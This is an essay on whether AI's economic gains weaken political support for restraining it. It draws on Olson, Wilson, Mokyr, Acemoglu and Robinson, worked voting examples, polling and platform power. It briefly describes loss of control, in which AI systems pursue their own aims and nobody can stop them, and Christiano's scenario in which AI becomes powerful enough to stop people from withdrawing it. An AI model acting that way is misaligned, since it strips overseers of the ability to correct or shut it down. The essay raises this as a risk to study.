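# Why AI's economic gains may weaken support for restraint, and when public attention to AI risk could change that

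## How supporters and opponents of a technology organise

Some people consider artificial intelligence (AI) dangerous enough that governments should slow, limit or stop its development. Whether governments do so depends on politics as well as on the danger, and one common argument holds that if AI makes most people better off, few of them will organise against it. Economists and political scientists have long studied who gains from policies in other industries, who loses, and which of these people organise. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups with much at stake organise more readily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. The political scientist James Q. Wilson later sorted regulation into four types, according to whether its costs and benefits are concentrated (falling heavily on a few) or diffuse (spread thinly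 over many).

### Which risks, and which policies

People worry about AI for different reasons. Some worry about everyday harms, such as a criminal cloning a voice to cheat a pensioner or a hiring program marking down good applicants. Others fear for their jobs. Still others fear catastrophe, meaning harm to whole societies or to humanity. This could come from a biological weapon designed with AI's help, or from loss of human control, in which AI systems pursue their own aims and nobody can correct or stop them.

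These risks do not all call for the same remedy. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, deals mainly with loss of control in an essay on slowing AI, and treats bioweapons, mass unemployment and the concentration of power as separate risks. Carlsmith guesses that counting these other risks strengthens the case for slowing down. Concentration of power complicates that case, because an international body strong enough to hold back AI everywhere might itself hold too much power.

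It also helps to distinguish four kinds of policy. Restraint means deliberately slowing, limiting or stopping a technology's development or use. Safety regulation sets rules on how people make or use a technology but lets it keep spreading. Compensation makes up for losses from economic change with payments or services. Local siting limits keep a facility out of a particular place. For AI, the facility is usually a data centre, a building full of the computers that train and run the systems.

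People who tell a pollster that they want the government to do more about AI might want different policies, and someone who wants one may not want the others. A researcher who fears loss of control may want a halt to the training of more capable systems. She may have no faith in safety tests that nobody yet knows how to design, and compensating displaced workers or moving a data centre would not address her fear. A hospital manager may want regulators to test diagnostic software so that more hospitals will buy it, which a halt would prevent. A translator who is losing commissions may use AI every day and ask only for retraining and a temporary income. A homeowner may oppose a nearby data centre because of its noise, then lose interest once the developer builds it elsewhere.

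Restraint is hardest to distinguish from safety regulation. Carlsmith thinks the law should forbid a company to proceed with dangerous AI development until a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards, based on evidence at least as detailed as regulators require for nuclear power or commercial flight. Such a law would be safety regulation if developers could meet the standard within months, but would amount to restraint if nobody could meet it for ten years. A company can also exercise restraint without government involvement. If it is ahead of its rivals, it can slow down alone and use its lead for safety work, though Carlsmith points out that it gains only as much time as it is ahead, and that rivals who keep going still pose the danger.

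### Why small groups organise and large ones often do not

Olson argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily act together to further it, even if they are all rational and agree on the goal. Many social scientists before him had assumed that they would. Suppose a group campaigns for a law that would benefit all its members, including those who gave nothing to the campaign. In a large group, one person's money or time will almost certainly not decide the result. A self-interested member therefore does best by giving nothing and hoping that others contribute, which economists call free riding. Since the others can reason in the same way, the campaign may never start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of air pollution: each of us gains from cleaner air whether or not we pollute it ourselves, so we pass laws that force everyone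 to pollute less. The political economist Elinor Ostrom records that Olson's argument soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

Group size affects whether members act, because they divide the gain among themselves. In the dictionary entry *collective action*, Olson (2008) first assumes that members are identical. One of two firms then gets half of whatever it wins for the industry by acting alone, one of ten gets a tenth, and one of a million gets a millionth. If a success is worth G to a group of n equal members and costs C to achieve, a member will pay for it alone only when G/n is greater than C.

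In a textbook example from OpenStax's *Special Interest Politics*, a rule against air pollution would cost ten companies $8 million each and be worth $10 to each of roughly 340 million Americans. The country would gain about $3.4 billion at a cost of $80 million. If $1 million of lobbying would settle the matter, any one of the companies would come out ahead by paying for all of it. No citizen would do so for a return of $10, and although a third of a cent from everyone would cover the sum, nobody has a reason to contribute.

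Olson found this pattern in the lobbies of his time. Of 421 American trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than twenty members, while consumers, taxpayers and migrant farm workers had large common interests and little or no organisation. Large groups did organise when they had what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. Some unions could make membership a condition of the job, medical associations offered journals and insurance, and farm organisations sold members cheap insurance. Their lobbying power was a by-product of these arrangements. People who would be a little safer if AI developed more slowly share no workplace and buy no insurance together, so they mostly cannot organise this way.

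Olson thought his theory offered little insight into charities and religious lobbies, whose members often act for someone other than themselves. In a footnote, he also considers people who work for a utopia. If they expect an infinite benefit, contributing becomes rational even in a large group, because a minute share of that benefit, or a minute increase in its probability, could outweigh what they give up. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone can reason the same way about preventing that. This would help explain why committed groups campaign against AI without selective incentives, but it gives no reason to expect a mass movement, because the reasoning motivates only people who already hold the belief.

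### Wilson's four types of regulatory politics

Wilson's theory concerns what happens when the groups on both sides of a policy face Olson's problem of getting organised, but one side finds it harder than the other. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, Wilson first explored the idea in an earlier book and developed it in 1980, after sending students to study how government agencies worked. The students were testing "capture" theory, the view that regulators end up serving the industries they regulate, which Wilson thought misguided. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, sets out the four types that resulted. The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012), a political scientist's recollection, describes them as widely used in political science.

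| Benefits of the policy | Costs of the policy | Wilson's name | Technology example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | Diffuse | Client politics | US airline regulation from 1938 |
| Concentrated | Concentrated | Interest group politics | Telecommunications rules |
| Diffuse | Diffuse | Majoritarian politics | Defence against asteroids |
| Diffuse | Concentrated | Entrepreneurial politics | The US car safety law of 1966 |

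Three of the examples come from *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter on political tactics. Airlines got a federal board that kept new competitors out and opposed lower fares until the late 1970s. Each passenger paid a little more as a result, and passengers had no organisation to object. In telecommunications, cable companies fight satellite providers and each other, and consumers hardly take part. Asteroid defence has almost no opponents, but also almost no organised supporters, so governments have little reason to hurry. The chapter predicts that this would change overnight if a large asteroid hit a populated area.

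Car safety is an example of the type of politics that seems least likely to produce a law. Everyone on the road stood to gain a small reduction in risk, while the cost of safer designs fell on a handful of manufacturers. Congress still acted, hoping to curb rising deaths and injuries, according to Mashaw and Harfst in *The Struggle for Auto Safety*. For the first time, the companies had to meet mandatory federal standards. In *NHTSA's Past and Potential*, Nader (2006) recalls working with reporters on the story for months while the companies' lawyer fought the bill in both chambers. Wilson's word "entrepreneurial" refers to people like Nader, who do the work that the beneficiaries have too little reason to do themselves.

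The typology has drawn two objections. DeLong reports that the legal scholar Peter Schuck asked how it handles the common case in which no one knows how the costs and benefits will be distributed. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* treats that distribution as partly a result of politics, since lawmakers can write a bill to spread the costs and benefits differently. It therefore sorts issues by whether each side has organised, which can change. People with rare diseases, for example, were once poorly organised, and drug companies saw no profit in treating them. Congressman Henry Waxman helped them organise, Congress passed subsidies, and companies developed many of the drugs the patients needed.

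### Where restraint on AI falls

Restraining AI would lower the risk of harm for everyone, including people not yet born, but nobody will be able to identify a disaster that restraint spared them. A few companies would lose sales, investment and perhaps their lead over rivals. Hundreds of millions of users would each lose something smaller, such as a better assistant next year or a cheaper service. Restraint therefore looks like Wilson's entrepreneurial politics when one considers the companies' losses, and like his majoritarian politics when one considers only the users'.

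Neither position is a good one for supporters of restraint. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* ranks both well below the types in which a policy's supporters have organised, though it has no hard numbers to back the ranking. American institutions also make it hard to pass new laws. A bill has to survive committees, two chambers, a possible veto and the courts, and opponents need to win at only one of these stages. The chapter cites Paul Burstein's study of a random sample of proposals before Congress in 1989–90, most of which failed. Continued AI development needs no new law, so these obstacles mostly hinder those who want to limit it. Users do not have to organise against restraint, because the companies will oppose it in their own interest and may call on users who depend on their services (a form of influence known as platform power).

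Besides money, the companies have the advantage that voters, as the legal scholar Cary Coglianese observes, have little incentive to learn about policy proposals, so they struggle to reward or punish the politicians responsible. Olson thought a single industry tends to get its way on matters that concern mainly itself, like a tariff or a tax loophole, because it is usually the only organised force present. On questions that divide the whole country, it meets unions and other large organisations, and can lose. The National Association of Manufacturers had spent as much as $5.5 million a year on politics and still could not stop measures it opposed from passing. This suggests that AI companies would be stronger over an obscure clause in a bill than over a national argument about whether to slow AI.

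Schuck's question is also especially relevant to AI. An accountant today cannot know whether AI will take her job, double her income or find a treatment for her illness. This uncertainty may weaken the incentive to organise on either side. It also means AI's position in Wilson's table could shift as people find out what they have gained or lost.

Some losses from AI are already easier to organise around than the risk of catastrophe. Job loss may affect a whole occupation, which may have a union, and people who live near a data centre can easily meet. These workers and neighbours could form a coalition with people who fear losing control of AI, in which groups with different motives act together for the same policy. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* attributes the appeal of coalitions to what each kind of group lacks. Businesses have money but few votes. Apple, for example, earned $39.5 billion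 in 2014 and employed under 100,000 people. The largest American teachers' union had a modest budget but more than 3.2 million members. Public interest groups have little money and few members, though their causes may be popular with people who have never thought of joining them. A coalition that combined these resources could turn entrepreneurial politics into a contest between two organised sides.

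Coalition partners usually want something in return for their support, and the coalition may have to change its demands to keep them. A union that joined a campaign to slow AI might settle for retraining money, and people living near a proposed data centre might stop campaigning once it was moved elsewhere. A researcher who joined to seek a halt to AI development would then have helped to win compensation and a limit on where data centres can be built, but not the halt.

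### Opinion and salience

People who never join an organisation can still vote. In a 1971 appendix, Olson agreed with a critic that politicians seeking votes may pass laws for consumers or farm workers who have no lobby. Voting takes so little effort that many people do it without weighing whether it is worthwhile. Olson illustrated this with Samuel Johnson's remark that the English would not pay twenty shillings to bring back the exiled Stuart kings, but would vote for their return by twenty to one if a vote could achieve it.

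The political influence of such a majority depends on salience, the weight that people give an issue when they vote or act. A voter may believe that AI should slow down and still choose a candidate on taxes or the price of food. Gun control in the United States is an example of this gap between opinion and salience. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, written in about 2015, reports that around 80 per cent of both Democrats and Republicans favoured stronger background checks on people who buy weapons at gun shows, but that Congress had defeated the proposal several times. The National Rifle Association, which opposed it, could mobilise members to vote against a politician over guns, while most of the people who told pollsters they wanted the checks posed no similar electoral threat.

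Elected politicians do sometimes act for an unorganised public, even before anyone has protested, if they expect voters to be angry at the next election. According to the same chapter, voters must also hold the politician responsible for what angered them, which often depends on whether they can trace it to something the politician did. A senator who lets an AI bill die quietly in committee is hard to blame years later for an accident that the bill might have prevented.

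## The argument that widely shared gains weaken support for restraint

A technology that makes most people richer changes who has a reason to organise. It gives its users something to lose from restraint and leaves fewer people with a grievance. The argument that AI will have this effect rests on five premises:

1. AI makes most people better off.
2. They notice the gain and credit AI for it.
3. People who gain will not back limits that would cost them the gain.
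4. People who lose are few, or receive compensation, or blame something other than AI.
5. Fear of AI's risks does not yet move enough voters by itself.

If all five hold, restraint has no lasting coalition behind it. A frightening accident might still rally public support for a few weeks, but a limit on AI would have to survive years of lobbying and several elections. This conclusion does not apply to safety regulation, which people can support while still enjoying AI.

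In a weak version of the argument, gains only deprive campaigners of recruits. A graphic designer whose income is rising stays away from meetings about the dangers of AI, even if she doesn't know that AI is the reason for the rise. She doesn't defend AI either, so campaigners could still win by beating the companies. In a strong version, gains create defenders. The designer credits AI with her higher income and cares enough about keeping it to vote against any candidate who would take it away.

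Some supporters of AI hope to bring the strong version about. City Journal, a conservative American magazine, has discussed how to build a pro-AI majority from groups of voters who disagree about almost everything else. It draws on polling by Echelon Insights, which sorted Americans into seven "tribes" by their views of 13 industries. One tribe, which is young, mostly male and likes nearly every new technology, has a net favourable view of AI of 84 points. It makes up only 13 per cent of the electorate.

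Whether people who gain from AI would resist a limit also depends on the limit. A ban on services they already use would take something from them, while a halt to the training of more capable systems would deprive them only of improvements they have not yet seen. A slower pace might deprive them of even less. The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026) cites the economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati, who argues that if firms adopt AI faster than workers can move to new jobs, the social damage may be permanent, even if the economy ends up with the same level of technology as one that adopted AI more slowly. Someone who accepted this argument could support a slower pace and expect the gains to arrive a few years later.

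### Earlier statements of the argument

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) anticipated part of the argument in *What failure looks like*, an essay about how people might gradually lose control of their future. In Christiano's story, AI becomes very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as raising company profits or reducing reported crime, while the things those measures were meant to track get worse. Informed people cannot agree on whether the world is in trouble, partly because "People really will be getting richer for a while." The wider public has a vague sense that something is wrong and may push for reform, but without a clear target. Some governments slow down and quickly fall behind the others in wealth and military strength.

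Christiano's remark about people getting richer therefore supports the weak version at most. He uses it to explain why elites would be unsure, and he does not predict that contented voters will defend AI. In his story, reform fails mainly because of confusion and international competition.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, comes closer to the premise about losers. In the scenario, American officials placate the public with job training and unemployment insurance, point to a historic stock market boom, and then focus on an arms race with China. But the officials still have to placate the public, so the boom alone has not won it over.

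Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI is "such a glittering prize" that civilisation will find it very difficult to restrain it at all. Amodei points to the trillions of dollars a year that companies could earn, and to data centres, which account for so much of America's growth that they tie the government's political interests to the companies' financial ones. These gains are concentrated, so Olson's theory predicts that the companies will organise to protect them however the public feels. Amodei does expect a public backlash, but against the wrong targets, such as the water that data centres use. Anthropic would itself lose from restraint, although it has lobbied for chip export controls and some regulation.

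Of the argument's premises, politicians tend to state only that AI makes people better off. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked US Vice President JD Vance how people would respond to a sense of their own obsolescence, Vance answered that technology more often makes workers productive than replaces them. As evidence, he said that America has more bank tellers now than when the cash machine arrived. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* replied that the number of tellers peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half. It added that moving car parts production to Mexico also raised productivity, but that particular American communities lost their jobs and much of their purpose. Fortune (2025) compared AI with free trade. Economists, executives and investors predicted that trade would bring long-run benefits, but millions of Americans felt that they had lost from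 it. Voters already seem wary of the promise that AI will make them better off. In a survey that Gizmodo covered, the message that AI's productivity would benefit everyone had a net trust rating of minus 20.

Other writers expect growth to strengthen opposition. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), from political scientist Andy Hall's newsletter Free Systems, considers a future in which AI raises output while destroying jobs. Financiers suffered alongside farmers and the unemployed in the Great Depression, which helped make the New Deal possible, but they would get richer in an AI boom. Hall argues that voters would be furious at being shut out of the boom and might stop it from arriving at all. The Irish Times column also expects that people may vote to slow AI, and cites an American poll in which 60 per cent of registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly and 6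 per cent too slowly.

### The older view that losers block new technology

Economic historians used to worry about the reverse problem, that people who stand to lose from an invention will organise to stop it. In *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, Mokyr (1992) argued that technological change always produces losers, while the people who ultimately gain are almost always consumers, who are too scattered to defend it. Since the losers could not win in the market, they turned to guild rules, licences, strikes and arson. In 1561 a Nuremberg coppersmith invented a better lathe, and the city council, influenced by the metal turners' guild, made him promise not to sell it outside his craft. England outlawed the gig mill, a cloth-finishing machine, in 1551, and Parliament lifted the ban only in 1809, after intense lobbying by both sides.

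Threatened businesses have also campaigned in the name of safety. According to Mokyr, American meatpackers pushed for the meat inspection laws of 1890 and 1891 to fend off competition from refrigerated railway cars. People who lose money and people who fear harm can therefore support the same law, including one that neither group could have passed alone.

Losers often failed to stop new technology, though. Riots by British handloom weavers in the 1820s did not slow the power loom, although riots by farm labourers at about the same time did slow the spread of threshing machines. Mokyr thought resistance was most likely to succeed when the losers lived close together, worked in an old trade and had organised before. The government's attitude was also crucial. Britain's government consistently sided with the innovators during the Industrial Revolution, despite plenty of resistance.

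Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, doubted that losing money alone explains why groups block technology. They knew of relatively few cases in which economic losers had stopped a major change. They also argued that a group powerful enough to block a technology could probably make more money by allowing it and taxing the proceeds. They concluded that powerful groups block a technology when it threatens their power, because a group that has lost power can no longer collect the tax.

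Their model has a monopolist who controls the government and faces a rival with a better technology. In simplified notation, the monopolist blocks the rival when

(q − s)R + P − sX > C

The monopolist stays in power with probability q if it blocks the rival and with probability s, which is no higher than q, if it lets the rival in. R is the revenue a ruler can extract from citizens, P the monopolist's profit from the old technology, X the tax it could collect from the rival, and C the cost of blocking. Suppose R = 100, P = 20, X = 30 and C = 5. If the monopolist is certain to keep power either way (q = s = 1), the left-hand side is −10 and it lets the rival in, even though its own business will fail. If letting the rival in would halve its chance of keeping power (s = 0.5), the left-hand side is 55 and it blocks the rival.

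Acemoglu and Robinson used this to explain why landowners tolerated industry in Britain and Germany, where they expected to keep their political power, while elites in Russia and Austria-Hungary obstructed it. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 kilometres of railway and the whole Habsburg empire had 1,357. Acemoglu and Robinson said their explanation of why the threat to elites' power differed between these countries was speculative. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), they added that elites are likely to block development only when they face little political competition and yet feel threatened.

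Mokyr's history counts against the strong version of the argument about AI, because it suggests that scattered consumers rarely defend the technologies they benefit from. But AI also has large, organised companies that can defend it. Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that displaced workers without political power will not stop AI, and that governments secure in their power will prefer to tax it. The model also suggests one reason why ordinary voters might want restraint even while they are gaining. Amodei observes that democracy depends partly on the economy's need for the whole population. If AI removed that need, voters would lose power even as their incomes rose, so they would have a motive to limit AI while they could still outvote its owners. They would act on that motive only if they foresaw the loss of power and gave it more weight than their current income.

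### A vote among 100 people

Suppose that AI makes 90 people in a community of 100 richer by $1,000 a year each and costs the other ten $6,000 a year each. The winners gain $90,000 in total and the losers lose $60,000, so the community is $30,000 better off. If everyone votes according to how AI affects their own income, a proposal to restrain it loses by 90 votes to ten.

The result depends on how many people gain as well as how much the community gains. Mokyr (1996), in *Innovation and Its Enemies*, points out that a market in effect gives people votes in proportion to their spending, while a democratic vote gives them one each. If ten people gained $12,000 each from AI and the other 90 lost $1,000 each, the community would still be $30,000 better off, but a referendum would reject AI by 90 to ten. Mokyr therefore thought that democracy and continuous innovation could be seriously at odds.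 The premise that AI benefits *most* people, and does not merely raise total income, removes that conflict.

A vote does not measure how much each person cares. Suppose, with the original numbers, that a $3,000 campaign would settle whether the community allows AI. A loser would come out ahead by paying for the whole campaign to avoid a $6,000 loss. No winner would spend $3,000 to protect $1,000, so at least four would have to share the bill, and they would run into Olson's free-rider problem. The losers' advantage shrinks in a larger population. In a country of 340 million people with the same proportions, the 34 million losers would also have a free-rider problem unless they shared a union, an employer or a town.

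Now suppose the community taxes each winner $400 and gives the money to the losers. The tax raises $36,000, or $3,600 for each loser, which still leaves each loser $2,400 worse off than before AI. Compensating them fully would take a tax of about $667 on each winner.

| Tax on each winner | Each winner's yearly gain | Each loser's yearly loss | Yearly risk of death that cancels a winner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
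| None | $1,000 | $6,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| $400 | $600 | $2,400 | About 1 in 17,000 |
| $667 | $333 | None | About 1 in 30,000 |

Even the $400 tax weakens the opposition, because no loser would then pay $3,000 alone to avoid a $2,400 loss. But the winners have to agree to the tax, and they can outvote the losers anyway. If the tax were certain to end all opposition, a purely self-interested winner would accept it only if she thought the losers had more than a 40 per cent chance of stopping AI without it.

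People who lose out from AI may not trust promises of compensation either. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, powerful groups block change because nobody can credibly promise to compensate them afterwards. A majority that votes for payments this year can repeal them once AI is established. Free Systems raises a related objection to OpenAI's proposed 32-hour working week and to the public wealth funds that both OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested. It likens these proposals to a settlement offer in a negotiation that has not yet begun. The people affected may take the offer and ask for more, or reject it because the companies responsible for the disruption designed it.

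The ten losers may also have other voters on their side. Free Systems cites the economist George Stigler, who observed in 1973 that economic changes shift far more votes than the people directly affected could cast. Later research suggests one reason is that voters judge the national economy partly by how their neighbours and people like them are doing. If each loser's misfortune turned four winners against AI, the vote would be tied at 50 each.

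### How small a risk would outweigh the gain

The example so far leaves out the danger from AI. Economists value small risks to life by how much people would pay to avoid them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, which economists would describe as valuing a life at $10 million. At that value, a winner who believed that AI exposed her to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year would see no net benefit from it, because the risk would offset her $1,000 gain.

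When a government taxes the winners from AI to pay the losers to stop objecting, it also leaves the winners with less reason to defend AI. After the $400 tax, a winner has only $600 of gains left to protect, and a yearly risk of about 1 in 17,000 is enough to cancel that out.

Many people who worry about AI believe the risk is much larger. Someone who thinks AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing her within ten years is assuming a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, and should turn down any gain of less than $10,000 a year. If 41 of the 90 winners thought the risk was above 1 in 10,000 and voted accordingly, they and the ten losers would have a majority.

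This calculation assumes that restraint would remove the whole risk. If a limit on American companies only halved the risk, because companies elsewhere carried on, a winner would give up her $1,000 only if she thought the risk was at least 1 in 5,000. But the calculation also counts only her own death. If AI might kill her children too, a lower risk would be reason enough to give up the money. People may also value safety more as they grow richer, as the economist Charles Jones has modelled.

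Believing in even a small risk would therefore be enough for this community to reject AI if people acted on that belief, so the premise about fear depends on how much attention people pay to the risk. Few people weigh a yearly probability of death from AI against their income, and little prompts them to start in a year without a disaster.

### Dependence on AI

The example also assumes that giving up AI would return people to life before it, which is realistic only in the early years. Once a company relies on AI to handle its accounts, it may close its accounting department, and the people who knew how to do the work retire or change trades. If the company then had to stop using AI, it would lose the original gain and also have to pay to rebuild the department. Suppose that after ten years this disruption would cost each winner $3,000 a year on top of the lost $1,000 gain. She would then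 accept restraint only if she believed the yearly risk was at least 1 in 2,500, four times the risk that would have persuaded her at the start.

*What failure looks like* describes an economy so reliant on automated systems that it could not recover if many of them failed together. Protecting people from this would take a large, deliberate effort to reduce their dependence on these systems, which Christiano expects might be very expensive. The essay also suggests that voters may not demand this effort in time, because they may need a clear warning before they act, and if people are good at fixing small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. They might then see persuasive evidence only after restraint had become much more costly.

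On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". He thought people would eventually be unable to reverse the change, because they would have no other way to get the work done and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them. Only the first of these obstacles to restraint is economic. If AI systems could stop people from withdrawing them, people would already have lost control, and majority support for restraint would make no difference.

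Dependence on AI is a greater obstacle to withdrawing it than to halting its development. If companies stopped training more capable systems, a hospital could keep the diagnostic software it already used. The country would forgo some growth and might fall behind rivals who continued. But a government can come to depend on the growth from AI's expansion before the public relies on AI. Data centres already account for a substantial part of American growth, so a halt that stopped their construction could slow the economy even if no user lost a service.

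## Whether people notice AI's gains and defend their source

### Who has gained so far

American businesses are producing more, but little of the increase has reached workers' pay. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), businesses outside farming produced 2.6 per cent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, with only 0.2 per cent more hours worked. Output per hour, or labour productivity, rose 2.4 per cent. Hourly pay rose 0.7 per cent after inflation, while non-financial corporations' profit per unit of output rose 18.7 per cent.

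For someone earning $60,000 a year, a rise of 0.7 per cent is $420, less than half of what each winner gained in the example of 100 people. Workers' share of what businesses produced fell to 52.7 per cent, the lowest since the figures began in 1947. It had stayed between 60 and 65 per cent from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). On a different measure, employees' pay was 49.6 per cent of all income in the economy in the same quarter, while corporate profits took a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

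Households receive much of this profit through shares. In a 2022 Federal Reserve survey, about 58 per cent of American families owned shares, either directly or through funds and retirement accounts. But the richest tenth of households hold close to nine-tenths of the total value. Most families therefore probably have a stake in the AI companies' success, though usually a small one.

AI may not have caused much of the rise in productivity. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) cites the economist Gregory Daco, who thinks most of the rise predates the AI boom and came from ordinary automation, cost-cutting and a decade of capital spending. Data centres also add less to growth than their cost suggests. The national accounts count an imported server as investment and then subtract the same amount as an import, so buying one adds nothing to gross domestic product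 (GDP). Net American imports of the large computers that fill data centres reached an annual pace of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from roughly $50 billion a year until 2023.

Researchers have measured clearer gains on particular tasks. City Journal cites a field study that found customer-support agents resolved 14 per cent more issues per hour with an AI assistant. The least experienced agents improved by 34 per cent, while the best hardly improved at all. In another study, professionals using AI finished writing tasks in 40 per cent less time. These results suggest that AI could help people who start furthest behind, but they do not show who keeps the gain. A call centre whose agents work faster could raise their pay, cut its prices, or handle the same calls with fewer agents.

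Free services are probably the most widespread gain so far, and GDP largely leaves them out because nobody pays for them. In 2025 the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans who use generative AI how much they would want to be paid to give it up for a month. The average was about $98, or nearly $1,200 a year for each user and about $97 billion a year for the country. These amounts are estimates of how much people value the services, not additions to their income.

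Large gains in national income are still forecasts. Conversable Economist, a blog by the managing editor of an economics journal, summarises a 2026 article by Charles Jones, who expects AI to add only modestly to growth for a decade or two. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, and neither electricity nor computers changed that rate for long. Jones argues that this is because the parts of the economy that improve least hold back the rest. Software, for example, is about 2 per cent of the economy, so even free software would not make people much richer. In one of Jones's illustrative calculations, AI that replaced all cognitive labour would raise GDP by 19 per cent, or an extra 0.9 per cent a year if spread over 20 years. AI might do more for human well-being by speeding up medical research than by raising incomes, according to the blog.

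How widely people will share AI's gains is also uncertain. Reuters reports that Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, described two possibilities. If AI companies keep competing, AI could become a cheap commodity with widely shared gains, as the internet did. If a few companies win, the gains could flow mostly to their owners. It is therefore plausible that AI already makes people who use its free services better off, but unproven that it raises most people's incomes.

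### Why people may not credit AI

Some people argue that AI will get less credit for its gains than blame for its losses, because the gains are harder to notice. If a supermarket chain uses AI to predict demand, throws away less food, and raises its prices by 2 per cent instead of 3, its customers see only a price rise. To notice that AI had saved them money, they would have to know what food would have cost without it. A layoff, by contrast, happens on a particular day to particular people, and the employer often gives a reason. If the same chain dismisses 200 stock planners and mentions AI in its press release, the planners and anyone who reads the news will know what to blame.

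Economists also have trouble telling how much AI contributes to economic gains. Roytburg reports that the US Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve both expect an AI productivity boom to make the country richer, while Daco credits older causes for the gains so far. Voters are unlikely to find it any easier. Even if wages rose by the extra 0.9 per cent a year in Jones's calculation, a worker on $60,000 would get only about $540 more in the first year, which an ordinary pay rise or a change in rent could easily hide.

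Voters can also blame AI for losses it did not cause. Labour's share of income began to fall early this century, long before chatbots were in use, but someone who hears in 2026 that the share has reached a record low may well suspect AI.

Free services are an exception. A woman who asks a chatbot to explain her blood test knows that AI helped her, even if she doesn't know whether it has affected her wages, her pension or the price of her groceries. Even so, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that more Americans expected AI to do harm than good in their day-to-day lives.

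Prosperity might improve people's opinion of AI even if they never connect the two. In October 2026, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, from the progressive polling group Navigator Research, compared people who felt confident about their own finances or the economy with people who felt uneasy about either. Among the confident, 44 per cent were more hopeful than anxious about AI and 29 per cent were more anxious than hopeful. Among the uneasy, 23 per cent were more hopeful and 49 per cent more anxious. This fits the weak version of the argument, in which contented people have less reason to campaign. But party loyalty may explain part of the difference, since Republicans were less anxious about AI than Democrats and, with a Republican in the White House, may also have felt better about the economy.

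### Users and non-users

If benefiting from AI led people to defend it, its heaviest users should be the least willing to limit it. Frequent users do view AI more favourably, with 40 per cent more hopeful than anxious and 26 per cent more anxious than hopeful in Navigator Research's October poll. Among people who seldom or never used AI, 11 per cent were more hopeful and 58 per cent were more anxious.

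Yet 62 per cent of the frequent users wanted more regulation of AI, as did 57 per cent of people who said they loved the technology, compared with 66 per cent of all respondents. If every American adopted the views of today's frequent users, support for more regulation would fall by only four points.

This comparison does not show how using AI changes people's views, because people who already like AI are more likely to take it up, and users may differ from non-users in age, sex or occupation. In the same poll, men were about evenly split between hope and anxiety, while women were more anxious than hopeful, by 45 per cent to 21.

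Frequent users who want more regulation may also be thinking of safety regulation rather than restraint. A better test of whether users defend AI would be to ask them about a particular limit after telling them what they would lose under it, which might change their answers. In research on the privacy paradox, people who tell pollsters they value privacy often give it up for slightly lower prices or a little more convenience.

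Supporters of AI do not assume that its users will defend it. In the Echelon Insights polling that City Journal uses, the two groups clearly favourable to AI make up only 30 per cent of voters. A third group, which likes technology in general but is slightly unfavourable to AI, would bring the total to 42 per cent.

### Platform power

Users who support regulation in a survey might still be angry if a law took away a service they relied on. Politicians who expect this anger may never propose the law. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), the political scientists Culpepper and Thelen call the company's resulting influence "platform power" and distinguish it from lobbying, campaign donations and threats to move jobs elsewhere.

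Loyalty to a service begins when people appreciate it and rely on it so much in their routines that they would struggle without it. Culpepper and Thelen point out that people love Lego but can live without it, while US Steel's customers depended on the company without loving it. Users of Amazon or Google tended to both love and depend on them. Platform companies took five of the top six places in a 2018 brand ranking by the polling firm YouGov.

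Politicians avoid restricting popular services because they expect complaints. A mayor considering a restriction, for example, might drop the idea before the company has to lobby her. Researchers struggle to confirm this because a law that nobody proposes leaves little evidence.

If a government does act, the company can mobilise its users. When American cities considered rules that Uber disliked, the company often added a button to its app that let riders send an objection to city hall. This largely overcame the free-rider problem that Olson described, because Uber paid for the organising and riders only had to tap the screen. Uber also controlled the message that officials received. In an interview with Good Authority, Thelen argued that this tactic works especially well in the United States, where unions are weak and competition law favours companies that deliver low prices.

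In 2020 Uber threatened to leave California unless voters passed Proposition 22, which exempted it from treating its drivers as employees. The measure passed with about 59 per cent of the vote. But Uber and similar companies had spent around $200 million on the campaign, so the result does not show how much riders' dependence on their services affected the vote.

The alliance between a company and its users can break when users discover that their interests conflict with the company's. In 2018, after news that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook users' data, 56 per cent of Americans in one poll named Facebook as the technology company they trusted least. Soon after, California's legislature took a sweeping online privacy bill from draft to law in a week.

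Events or campaigns can also lead users to think as citizens instead of consumers. When Uber arrived in Denmark, taxi companies argued that its low fares depended on drivers who evaded tax. Danish riders had the same interest in cheap trips as riders elsewhere, but the debate was about whether everyone was paying their share. Unions took up the issue because taxes pay for the Danish welfare state, and the largest union commissioned comic videos in which an Uber enthusiast called "Poul Uberman" is shown how Uber harms public services. The videos drew more than 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people, and Uber withdrew from Denmark in 2017.

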